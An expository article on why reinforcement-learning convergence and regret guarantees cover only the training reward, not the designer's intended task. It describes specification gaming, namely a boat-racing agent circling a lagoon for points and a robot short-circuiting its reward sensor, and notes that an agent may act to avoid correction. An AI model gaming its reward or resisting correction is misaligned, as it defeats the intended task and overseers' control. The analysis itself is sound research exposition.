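# Why reinforcement-learning convergence and regret guarantees do not cover the designer's intended task

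## What do convergence, sample-complexity and regret guarantees promise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. The agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers either write a formula for the reward or fit one to data. Since the late 1980s, researchers have proved theorems about when particular algorithms succeed at collecting reward.

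A convergence guarantee means that an algorithm's estimates approach the optimum if training continues forever. A sample-complexity guarantee bounds how much experience the algorithm needs to get close to the optimum. A regret guarantee bounds the total reward the algorithm loses, relative to the optimum, while it learns. In all three, the optimum is the best achievable score on the training reward, which is the reward the algorithm receives. The designer usually wants a task done and chooses a reward in the hope that a high score will mean the task is done.

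### A greenhouse with one pump

In a simple example, a controller waters a greenhouse bed with a pump. Every hour it reads a sensor, which shows the soil as moist or dry, and either runs the pump or leaves it off. Running the pump makes the soil moist by the next hour. With the pump off, dry soil stays dry, and moist soil has an even chance of drying out. The reward is 1 for an hour of moist soil with the pump off, 0.5 for an hour of moist soil with the pump on, because water costs money, and 0 for any hour of dry soil.

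This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. An MDP has states (here, moist and dry), actions (here, pump on and pump off), transition probabilities, a reward function, a starting distribution over states and, in most versions, a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

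A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards that a policy collects. Most of the theory discounts it, so that a reward s steps ahead counts for γ to the power s, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten hours away counts for about a third of one now. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and for the greenhouse it takes two lines of algebra. Under the policy "pump only when dry", moist soil earns 1 and then leads to moist or dry soil with equal chance, while dry soil earns 0 and then leads to moist soil:

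V(moist) = 1 + 0.9 × [½ V(moist) + ½ V(dry)]

V(dry) = 0 + 0.9 × V(moist)

The solution is V(moist) = 6.90 and V(dry) = 6.21. The same algebra gives the values of all four policies that each take a fixed action in each state.

| Policy | Value from moist | Value from dry | Long-run average reward per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pump only when dry | 6.90 | 6.21 | 0.67 |
| Pump always | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
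| Pump only when moist | 5.00 | 0 | 0.50 from moist, 0 from dry |
| Never pump | 1.82 | 0 | 0 |

"Pump only when dry" has the highest value from both states, so it is the optimal policy. Every finite discounted MDP has at least one policy that is best from all states.

Regret is the return lost relative to the best policy. Suppose a controller starts from moist soil, pumps every hour for 300 hours, and collects a return of 150. The optimal policy averages two thirds per hour, or 200 over the same period, so the regret is 50. Its fuller name is training regret, because it is calculated from the training reward.

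Anyone who knows the transition probabilities and the rewards can work out the table by hand. A reinforcement-learning algorithm starts without the transition probabilities, and often without the rewards, so it has to learn by acting. While it tries unfamiliar actions, it can't take the action that looks best so far, and much of the theory concerns this trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

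### Convergence: Q-learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis of 1989. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the largest entry for s′]

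The step size α sets how far a new observation moves the old estimate. In the greenhouse example, every table entry starts at zero and α = 0.5. The soil is moist, and the controller leaves the pump off, earns a reward of 1 and finds that the soil has dried out. The entry for (moist, off) rises from 0 to 0.5. The controller then pumps, earns 0 and finds moist soil. The entry for (dry, on) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because the best action in moist soil now has an estimated value of 0.5. Updates like this pass information about rewards back to the states and actions that lead to them.

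Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal action values with probability 1, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own entry in a look-up table.
- The rewards stay within some fixed bound.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the successive step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

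The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... meet the last condition. Their sum grows without limit, so the estimates can move any distance from a bad starting point, but they still shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. In the greenhouse, the entries approach 6.90 (moist, off), 6.71 (moist, on), 6.21 (dry, on) and 5.59 (dry, off). Choosing the action with the larger entry in each state gives the optimal policy.

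The proof makes the role of the rewards easy to see. Watkins and Dayan imagine a deck of cards, each recording one step of experience, including whatever reward the environment gave. They then use the deck to define an artificial decision process. Taking an action in this process means searching down the deck for a card with the same state and action, and accepting or rejecting it with a probability that depends on the step size. An accepted card supplies the reward and the next state. The Q-table after n steps is exactly optimal for the process that the first n cards define. As the deck grows, the artificial process's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real process, and so do its optimal values.

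This theorem does not say how long convergence will take. It also does not specify how the agent should ensure that it tries every action in every state infinitely often, a gap that *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) points out. A greenhouse controller that chooses its action by coin toss every hour forever meets the condition, so its table converges to the optimal values even though its behaviour never improves. The theorem also depends on the look-up table. Watkins showed that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations, so the theorem does not cover neural networks.

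### Sample complexity: E3 and the PAC-MDP algorithms

Kearns and Singh bounded the time their algorithm, E3, needs to find a near-optimal policy. The user picks an accuracy ε and a tolerated failure probability δ. In the discounted case, E3 halts in some state and outputs a policy whose value from that state is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of actions and the computation time grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states, the largest reward and the horizon time 1/(1 − γ).

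The horizon time appears because discounting makes the far future nearly worthless. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, 46 steps are enough to determine a policy's value to within 0.1 by Kearns and Singh's formula. Discounting is also why the guarantee concerns the policy at the end of learning, because rewards lost early count most and later success can't make up for them. Kearns and Singh caution that the agent must observe the true state of the environment and that the number of states must be small enough to handle one by one.

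Later work settled on a slightly different measure that lets the algorithm run without halting. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) uses Sham Kakade's definition, in which an algorithm's sample complexity is the number of time steps at which the value of its current policy, from the agent's current state, is more than ε below that of the optimal policy. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" in MDPs) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, that number stays below some polynomial in the numbers of states S and actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

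Strehl and colleagues give bounds for two such algorithms, for rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out logarithmic factors:

- R-MAX: S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)
- Delayed Q-learning: SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸)

R-MAX estimates a full model of the environment, with a probability for each combination of state, action and next state, which is why its bound contains S². Delayed Q-learning keeps only a table of values, and its bound grows more slowly with S but faster with 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the discount factor alone multiplies the first bound by a million and the second by a hundred million.

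A PAC-MDP bound limits only the number of bad steps. As Strehl and colleagues note, the definition does not limit when they happen or how bad they are. An algorithm could perform well for a year and then take some of the bad steps the bound permits in a single afternoon.

### Regret: UCB1 and UCRL2

Regret bounds take the size of each loss into account. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a row of gambling machines that each pay random rewards from their own fixed, unknown distribution. It is in effect an MDP with a single state. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) studies a rule named UCB1, which plays every machine once and then always plays the machine with the highest index. A machine's index is its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln n / m), where n is the number of plays overall and m is the number on that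 machine. A machine with few plays has a large bonus, so the rule keeps returning to it until the data show that it is worse.

For K machines with any reward distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, the expected regret after n plays is at most

8 × Σ (ln n / Δ) + (1 + π²/3) × Σ Δ

where Δ is the gap between a machine's mean reward and the best mean, and both sums run over the inferior machines. The argument is short. UCB1 can pick an inferior machine only if the best machine's average has come out unusually low, or the inferior machine's average has come out unusually high, or the inferior machine's bonus still exceeds half its gap. After 8 ln n / Δ² plays of that machine the bonus is too small for this last case. The two kinds of bad luck have such low probability at each stage that, summed over all time, they add only a constant number of plays.

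For two machines that pay 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.6, the bound is 185 after 1,000 plays and 308 after 100,000, or 0.19 and 0.003 per play. Such regret is sublinear, which means that the total may grow for ever, but more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. Constant exploration does not achieve sublinear regret. A rule that plays a random machine a tenth of the time loses on average 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015 per play from exploration alone, however long it runs.

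MDPs are harder because a bad action can reduce later rewards as well as the immediate one, by leaving the agent in a state that takes a long time to get back from. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difficulty with the diameter D. Each ordered pair of states has a shortest average travel time, achieved by the policy that gets from the first to the second fastest, and D is the largest of these times. In the greenhouse, getting from dry to moist takes one hour and getting from moist to dry takes two on average, so D = 2.

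At the start of each round, their algorithm, UCRL2, estimates mean rewards and transition probabilities from all its data and draws a confidence region around the estimates. It then finds an MDP in that region with the highest achievable average reward, along with a nearly optimal policy for that MDP. It follows this policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. The agent earns high rewards if the chosen MDP is close to the true one, but if the MDP is too optimistic, the agent collects data that contradict it and the region shrinks.

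Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state and for every number of steps T above 1, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ))

where S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. The regret is undiscounted: T times the optimal average reward, minus the reward actually collected. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm it rises with √T, so four times as many steps mean about twice the regret and half the loss per step.

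The bound is meaningful only if D is finite, which rules out environments with unrecoverable mistakes. Some papers avoid this requirement by changing what the agent is compared with. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) also studies a discounted version of regret, which compares the agent with the best it could do from the states it has reached. Sublinear bounds on this regret don't require assuming that the agent can return to better states, because the comparison is always with what is achievable from where the agent is.

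The UCRL2 bound is very loose as a numerical forecast. For the greenhouse, with δ = 0.05, it limits the average loss per hour to 0.79 after a million hours, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 0.67. After a hundred million hours the limit is 0.089. The formula has to cover the worst environment with the same S, A and D. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) remark in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms often do far better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest.

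### How far the theory has got

Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm there is some MDP on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT). UCRL2's own bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of about √(DS), and closing that gap took more than a decade. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first computationally practical algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithms without advance knowledge of the environment. "Minimax optimal" means that no algorithm can have a better worst case over the whole class of environments. Their bound replaces D with a smaller quantity, the span, which is the largest long-run advantage one starting state can have over another and equals two thirds in the greenhouse.

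According to Zamir, Zurek and Chen, Boone and Zhang's algorithm reaches the optimal rate only after a number of steps proportional to S⁴⁰A²⁰ times the tenth power of the span. With S = 2 states and A = 2 actions, S⁴⁰A²⁰ is 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion. For Zamir, Zurek and Chen's own algorithm, with the span known in advance, the corresponding factor is S³A, which is 16.

Researchers have made the most progress on episodic problems, where the environment restarts after every H steps. For problems with a finite number of states (S) and actions (A), Zhang and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √(SAH³K) over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors, that holds from the first episode. This implies a sample complexity of about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of optimal. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, October 2026) removed the logarithmic factors for large enough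 K, giving an algorithm whose expected regret is of order √(SAH³K), which matches the lower bound. Worst-case regret in this finite, episodic setting is therefore settled up to a constant factor when K is large.

### What is given and what follows

A theorem of this type takes certain objects as given and draws a conclusion about others. Both are listed below for the four representative results.

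| Theorem | Reward (given) | States (given) | Environments covered (given) | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Any, within a fixed bound | Finite, one table entry per state-action pair | Any finite MDP in which the agent tries everything infinitely often | Value estimates reach the optimum for that reward in the limit |
| PAC-MDP (R-MAX) | Any, between 0 and 1 | Finite, observed | Any finite discounted MDP | Few steps with a policy more than ε below the optimum for that reward |
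| UCB1 | Any distributions between 0 and 1 | One | Any set of machines with fixed means | Regret of order ln n, in that reward |
| UCRL2 | Any, between 0 and 1 | Finite, observed | Any fixed MDP with finite diameter | Regret of order DS√(AT), up to logarithms, in that reward |

These guarantees treat the reward function as part of the problem before learning begins, though the algorithm may still have to discover it. UCB1 and UCRL2 start with no information about the rewards except their range and estimate them from samples. In the episodic analysis by Zamir and colleagues, the algorithm receives the whole reward function at the start, and only the transition probabilities and starting distribution are unknown.

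The theorems place almost no restrictions on the reward. Rewards must stay within some range, but the choice of range is a convention. Jaksch and colleagues note that the same bounds hold for rewards between any two limits, multiplied by the distance between the limits. The theorems have the form "for every bounded reward function r, and every environment in the class, the algorithm run on r does nearly as well as possible, measured by r". The same r is both the source of the learning signal and the measure of the algorithm's performance.

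We can check this in the greenhouse example by changing the reward to 1 for every hour the pump runs and 0 for every other hour, whatever the state of the soil. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. Q-learning still meets the conditions for convergence, but its table now converges to 10 for "pump on" and 9 for "pump off" in both states, so it learns to pump constantly. UCRL2's bound doesn't change, because S, A and D don't depend on the reward. After a hundred million hours, the average loss is again at most 0.089 per hour, measured in hours of pumping.

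## Why does a theorem that holds for every reward not reach the intended task?

The greenhouse controller that earns 1 for every hour of pumping ends up pumping constantly. Suppose the grower still wants the moist soil and low water bill that the original reward encouraged. Under that original reward, constant pumping earns 0.5 per hour and the best policy earns 0.67, so the grower loses 0.17 every hour. The controller's regret per hour, measured by the pumping reward, still shrinks towards zero.

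The intended reward is a second reward function, alongside the training reward, that we assume scores behaviour exactly as the designer would. Designers rarely write it down, and the algorithm normally never observes it. We use it in analysis to express "the agent performs the task" as a statement about returns. Intended regret is regret measured with the intended reward.

### The missing premise

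With r for the training reward and r* for the intended reward, the argument has four steps.

1. The guarantee: for every bounded reward r, the policy that the algorithm learns from r loses little against the best policy, measured by r.
2. The claim about the task: the policy that the algorithm learned from r loses little against the best policy, measured by r*.
3. Getting from the guarantee to the claim takes a premise about how r relates to r*, for instance that they are the same function.
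4. None of the theorems' conditions involves r*.

Because r* is itself a bounded reward function, a theorem about every bounded reward covers it. Substituting r* for r shows that the policy the algorithm learns from r* loses little, measured by r*. But that result applies to a training run in which the algorithm received r* after each action, and the grower's controller received a count of pumping hours instead. The theorem uses the same reward as both the learning signal and the measure of success, so it does not guarantee that a policy learned from r loses little when measured by r*.

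Current definitions also use one reward throughout. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) measure both an algorithm's regret and the quality of a learned policy by the reward of the decision process in which the algorithm learns.

This shows only that the guarantee does not imply good performance on the intended task. An agent can still satisfy the guarantee and do the task well. How often designers' rewards lead to this is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

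### A boat race with two options

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that did very well on its training reward but badly on the task. The researchers trained it on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

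The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each circle to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could reach by completing the course normally.

A video game has far too many states for the theorems of the previous section to be much use. A version with only two options keeps the conflict and falls under UCB1's theorem. On each play the agent either finishes the race or loops in the lagoon, with these rewards:

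| Option | Training reward | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finish | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Loop | 0.9 | 0 |

The training rewards match the average payments of the two machines in the earlier UCB1 example, so the same bound applies. For 100,000 plays the calculation goes like this:

- A finish costs 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in training reward, and a loop costs nothing.
- Expected training regret is at most 8 × ln(100,000) / 0.3 + (1 + π²/3) × 0.3 = 307.0 + 1.3 = 308.3.
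- Only finishes add to training regret, so the expected number of finishes is at most 308.3 / 0.3, or about 1,028.
- The remaining plays, at least 98,972 of them, are loops, and each loop costs 1.0 in intended reward.
- Expected intended regret is therefore at least 98,972, out of a possible 100,000.

Longer training makes the contrast sharper.

| Plays | Training regret, at most | Finishes, at most | Intended regret, at least |
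| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 185 | 618 | 382 |
| 100,000 | 308 | 1,028 | 98,972 |
| 1,000,000 | 370 | 1,232 | 998,768 |

An agent that chose each of 100,000 plays by coin toss would have a training regret of 15,000, about fifty times UCB1's limit. Its intended regret would be 50,000, about half of UCB1's.

Improving the algorithm makes the outcome worse for the designer. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a version of UCB1 with a smaller exploration bonus reduces the constant in the bound from 8 to 6. In the boat race, this lowers the limit on finishes to 772 and raises the minimum intended regret to 99,228. Auer and colleagues cite a 1985 result of Lai and Robbins that limits how far such improvements can go. For large n, an algorithm that learns well on every set of machines must still play an inferior machine about ln n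 / D times, where D measures how easily data tell the two machines apart. If finishing and looping give rewards of 0 or 1 at random, with averages of 0.6 and 0.9, an algorithm that explored as efficiently as possible would finish the race about 37 times in 100,000 plays.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, make the same point about algorithms in general. If the specification is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer wanted. They attribute the failure to the task specification, not to a flaw in the algorithm. They add that an agent exploiting a loophole is a good sign if the aim is only to test reinforcement-learning algorithms.

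The guarantee still has a bearing on the intended task in the boat race. Anyone who has both columns of the reward table can use it to prove that the agent will almost never finish. If the designer had instead wanted looping, with looping worth 1 and finishing worth 0, the same guarantee would prove that the agent does well on the intended task, with intended regret of at most 1,028 after 100,000 plays.

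When one option has the highest training reward and is also best by the intended reward, UCB1's intended regret grows no faster than ln n. If that option isn't best by the intended reward, intended regret grows in proportion to n. The theorem doesn't determine which case applies, because that depends on the intended reward. A regret guarantee therefore supports a conclusion about the intended task only when combined with information about how the two rewards compare.

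A designer can write a reward function without knowing which policy collects the most reward. OpenAI's researchers knew they wanted the boat to finish, but they didn't know that the lagoon existed or how many points the boat could earn by circling in it. In terms of the table, they were missing an entry in the training column.

### Worlds the agent cannot tell apart

An outside observer who sees both the training reward and the intended reward can predict the failure, but the agent receives only the training reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove that without further assumptions, no agent can reliably work out what the designer wanted, even if it is designed to doubt that reward.

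They add a second reward to the MDP. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which a corruption function for that state turns into the reward the agent observes. Here, the true reward is the intended reward and the observed reward is the training reward. In the boat race, the corruption function raises the observed reward in the lagoon. In another of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making the sensor read the maximum. The model treats errors from a badly chosen score and a broken sensor the same way.

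An agent in this model is any rule that picks the next action from the history of states, actions and observed rewards. That includes every learning algorithm in the previous section and any algorithm that tries to correct for corruption. Regret is how much less true reward the agent earns than a policy chosen with knowledge of the true rewards.

The theorem is a "no free lunch" theorem, a result showing that no method does well across all possible problems. Suppose that any true reward function could occur with any corruption function. Then for every agent, every starting state and every number of steps t, the agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any agent could have.

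The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

1. Take a world in which state s has true reward R(s). Its mirror image has the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but the true reward of s is 1 − R(s).
2. Choose the mirror world's corruption function so that it first undoes this flip and then applies the original corruption. The observed reward of every state is now the same in both worlds.
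3. The agent therefore receives the same information in both worlds and behaves in the same way. If its expected true return over t steps is G in the original world, it is t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can get in the original world. The highest return in the mirror world is t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.
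5. The two regrets add up to M − m, whatever G is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
6. The largest possible regret in a world is M − m. Starting the argument from the world where M − m is greatest gives the theorem.

The boat race and its mirror world are such a pair. In the mirror world, the designer wants the boat to loop, so looping has a true reward of 1 and finishing has a true reward of 0, while the points stay at 0.9 for looping and 0.6 for finishing. Over 100,000 plays, UCB1's regret in true reward is at least 98,972 in the original world and at most 1,028 in the mirror world, and the two always sum to 100,000. The coin-tossing agent's regret is 50,000 in each world, and no agent has a better worst case across the two.

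The agent can't immediately dismiss the mirror world, as anyone who hears the words "boat race" would, because its data doesn't include what people know about races. Everitt and colleagues similarly say that if the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, it must allow that the cake reward may be corrupt and the shower reward correct.

The four-step argument shows that the existing theorems lack a premise they would need to cover the intended task. The no-free-lunch theorem also rules out any future theorem that would guarantee low intended regret for every combination of true and observed reward, however the agent works.

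Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a related result about policies that have no way of learning the true reward. He measures proportional regret, the share of attainable value that a policy loses:

(best value − value of the policy) / (best value − worst value)

Proportional regret is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for the worst one. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it unchanged. Reversing the sign of the reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy with proportional regret x under a reward has 1 − x under the reversed reward. One of those two numbers is at least ½. So if the possible true rewards include some reward function and its reversed copy, every policy has a worst-case proportional regret of at least ½, unless all policies do equally well under that reward.

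Turner's condition is much easier to meet because it needs just one opposed pair, whereas Everitt and colleagues allow every reward function and every corruption function. But his policies receive no evidence, while the agents in the corrupted-reward theorem receive plenty of evidence that turns out to be useless.

Turner also considers a supervisor who, after t steps, can replace the agent's policy with the optimal one for the true reward. If, until then, the agent stays where it can return to its starting state within k steps, the worst-case proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t + k). With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, that is 0.14, well below one half. The bound depends on the agent being able to go back. If its first move is an irreversible choice between two states, and which state is better depends on the true reward, the supervisor cannot undo a wrong choice. Turner calls the assumption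 of perfect correction unrealistic and notes that an agent may act to avoid being corrected.

### When most of the rewards are correct

Everitt and colleagues consider their no-free-lunch theorem unsurprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. In practice, designers choose rewards with the task in mind, so allowing for every possible mismatch is far too pessimistic. The theorem is useful because it shows that anyone who wants a guarantee must state how the observed reward is connected to the true one.

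They therefore try much more favorable assumptions. Some states may be known to be safe, meaning their observed reward is correct, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay where it is, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of ½ or more.

Under these assumptions, they consider two agents that use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about which world they are in. One maximizes expected observed reward. The other maximizes expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, so it should avoid a state that it believes to be corrupt. For any number n of risky states, and any q from 2 to n, they construct a class of worlds in which both agents' worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n. With ten risky states, each agent's worst-case loss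 approaches 0.9 per step, when the most it could earn is 1.

Suppose an agent can reach any of ten states in one step, and the observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0, one for each state. After exploring, the agent settles in a favourite state, say the one with an observed reward of 1.0. Now suppose the true reward there is 0.1, the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0, and the other eight observed rewards are correct. Only two states are corrupt, and high true rewards are as common as they would be if all ten observed rewards were correct. The agent sees the same rewards in either case, so it stays in its favourite state and earns a true reward of 0.1 per step when it could earn 1.0.

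The agent that tries to maximize true reward fails in the same way because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. It ends up preferring one value of the observed reward, and that value is misleading in some world in the class. The proof requires that the agent's initial beliefs leave it with a single preferred state, which is true of almost all possible beliefs. Everitt and colleagues note that tabular Q-learning converges to the behaviour of the other agent, which maximizes observed reward, so reaching the optimum guaranteed by the convergence theorems produces the high regret.

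This is still a worst-case result. It shows that some class of worlds includes at least one where these agents fail badly. An agent with accurate beliefs could give that world a low probability and do well on average, and the theorem does not rule this out. It does show that we cannot infer "the agent will do nearly as well as possible" from "nearly all the rewards are right". An optimizer seeks out the highest observed reward rather than sampling states at random, so a single corrupt state is enough to cause failure if it has the highest observed reward.

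Another way to connect the observed and true rewards would be to assume a limit on the size of each error. The next section covers the bounds that follow from this assumption. Everitt and colleagues considered it but rejected it for their purposes because all of their motivating examples violate it. In the lagoon and shower examples, the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can show that the reward is overstated. The agent can identify the true reward if it can also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, such as a supervisor's evaluation, provided that two conditions hold. At most q states may give false reports, and each state's reward must be visible either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, reports on the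 same state from three different states are enough, since at most one can be false and the other two will agree.

Under these conditions, an agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time. In the proof, the agent then runs UCRL2 on the learned rewards, so the ordinary regret bound holds for regret measured in true reward. The guarantee covers the intended task here because the extra assumptions make the training reward and the intended reward the same function. Whether feedback from real people satisfies such assumptions is a separate problem.

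### Three parts of the shortfall

So far the agent has been scored in the environment where it learned. In practice, engineers often train a policy in a simulator, freeze it, and use it elsewhere. They may also stop training before the policy is close to optimal. A wrong reward is therefore one of several reasons a trained policy might perform poorly.

Researchers classify these reasons in different ways. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies and what the system actually does. Failures can then occur between the intended task and the proxy, or between the proxy and the system's behaviour, and a change of environment is not a separate category. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment, together with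 the reward, as part of the task specification.

Robotics researchers, who often move policies from simulators to real machines, usually distinguish a mismatch in the reward from other differences between simulation and reality. *Physical AI* (2026) lists a dynamics gap, a distribution gap, where training leaves out objects or starting conditions the robot will meet, and an objective gap, where success in simulation is not real success. For example, a simulator might give credit for inserting a part to the right depth even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) likewise treats a "reward gap" separately from differences in what the agent observes.

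For the purposes of the guarantees, a split into three parts is the most useful, and it can be made exact. Call the best policy for the intended reward in the deployment environment the ideal policy. The shortfall is the difference between the intended return of the ideal policy and that of the trained policy, both in deployment. It is the sum of the following:

- **Reward against task.** The amount by which the training reward undervalues the ideal policy, plus the amount by which it overvalues the trained policy. Both comparisons are with the intended reward, in the training environment.
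- **Training environment against deployment.** The amount the ideal policy gains by moving from training to deployment, plus the amount the trained policy loses by the same move. Both use the intended reward.
- **Trained policy against training optimum.** The training return of the ideal policy minus that of the trained policy, in the training environment. This can't exceed the trained policy's loss against the training optimum, since no policy beats that optimum.

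Adding the terms confirms the identity, because every return except the two in the shortfall appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The two rewards must be in the same units. Convergence, sample-complexity and regret theorems bound only the last part.

Three examples show how the parts combine. In the first, the boat-race agent always loops. In the second, a greenhouse controller has learned the optimal policy, "pump only when dry", from the correct reward, but the pump wears out after training. The worn pump can still keep moist soil moist, but it has only a one-in-four chance of making dry soil moist within the hour. The learned policy now keeps the soil moist a third of the time and earns 1/3 per hour, while pumping constantly would earn 1/2. In the third, the greenhouse controller has the correct reward and a working pump but tosses a coin every hour. It earns 1/2 per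 hour when 2/3 is possible.

| Example | Reward against task | Training environment against deployment | Trained policy against training optimum | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat race, per play | 1.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Worn pump, per hour | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| Coin toss, per hour | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The last part is negative in the first two examples because the trained policy collects more training reward than the ideal policy would. In the boat race, the points undervalue finishing by 0.4 and overvalue looping by 0.9. These errors add up to 1.3, and subtracting the agent's 0.3 advantage in points leaves a total of 1.0.

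The environment part depends on how much the scores of these two policies change between environments, and this change can be small even when the environments differ greatly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) likewise distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in a given policy's score. A policy that is robust to the differences between the environments can still transfer successfully.

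An existing formal bound also separates the sources of error. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the difference between a policy's simulated and real performance by a sum of separate terms for errors in the simulator's rewards, its transition probabilities and the agent's observations.

In practice, the parts are not always independent. A reward that is correct in simulation can become wrong on a real machine because it relies on a sensor that behaves differently there. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* names such cascading mismatches as one cause of the reward gap. It still matters which part is large because each gap needs its own remedy, as *Physical AI* stresses. The coin-tossing controller only has to start acting on the values it has learned. The controller with the worn pump needs training data from that pump. The boat's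 designer has to change the reward, because more training on the same points would not help.

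## How close must the training reward be to the intended one?

A designer who replaces a faulty reward usually gets another imperfect one, so it matters how much error a guarantee allows. If the training reward is close to the intended reward at every state and action, low regret under the training reward implies low regret under the intended one.

### A small error everywhere

The proof uses the visit distribution, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state. Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do, so with γ = 0.9 the visits add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Starting from moist soil, the greenhouse policy "pump only when dry" spends 6.90 of these ten discounted hours with moist soil and the pump off, and 3.10 with dry soil and the pump on. A policy's return is the sum of each state-action pair's visits times its reward. Here that is 6.90 × 1 + 3.10 × 0 = 6.90, as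 in the earlier table.

Suppose the training reward r and the intended reward r* differ by at most e at every state and action.

1. Replacing r with r* changes the reward on each visit by at most e, and the visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). Any policy's training return and intended return therefore differ by at most e/(1 − γ).
2. Suppose the learned policy has training regret d. The best policy for r* then beats it by at most d in training return, since no policy beats it by more.
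3. When we measure both policies by r* instead, the best policy can gain at most e/(1 − γ), and the learned policy can lose at most the same amount.
4. The intended regret is therefore at most d + 2e/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the extra term is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the wrong reward adds at most 2% of that to the regret. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a regret bound the same way, starting from a lemma that the largest difference between two rewards limits the difference in any policy's return.

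No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a single state has two actions that both have a training reward of 0.5, but their intended rewards are 0.51 and 0.49. An agent that always takes the action with the lower intended reward has no training regret, but it loses 0.02 per step in intended reward, or 2 over the whole discounted future.

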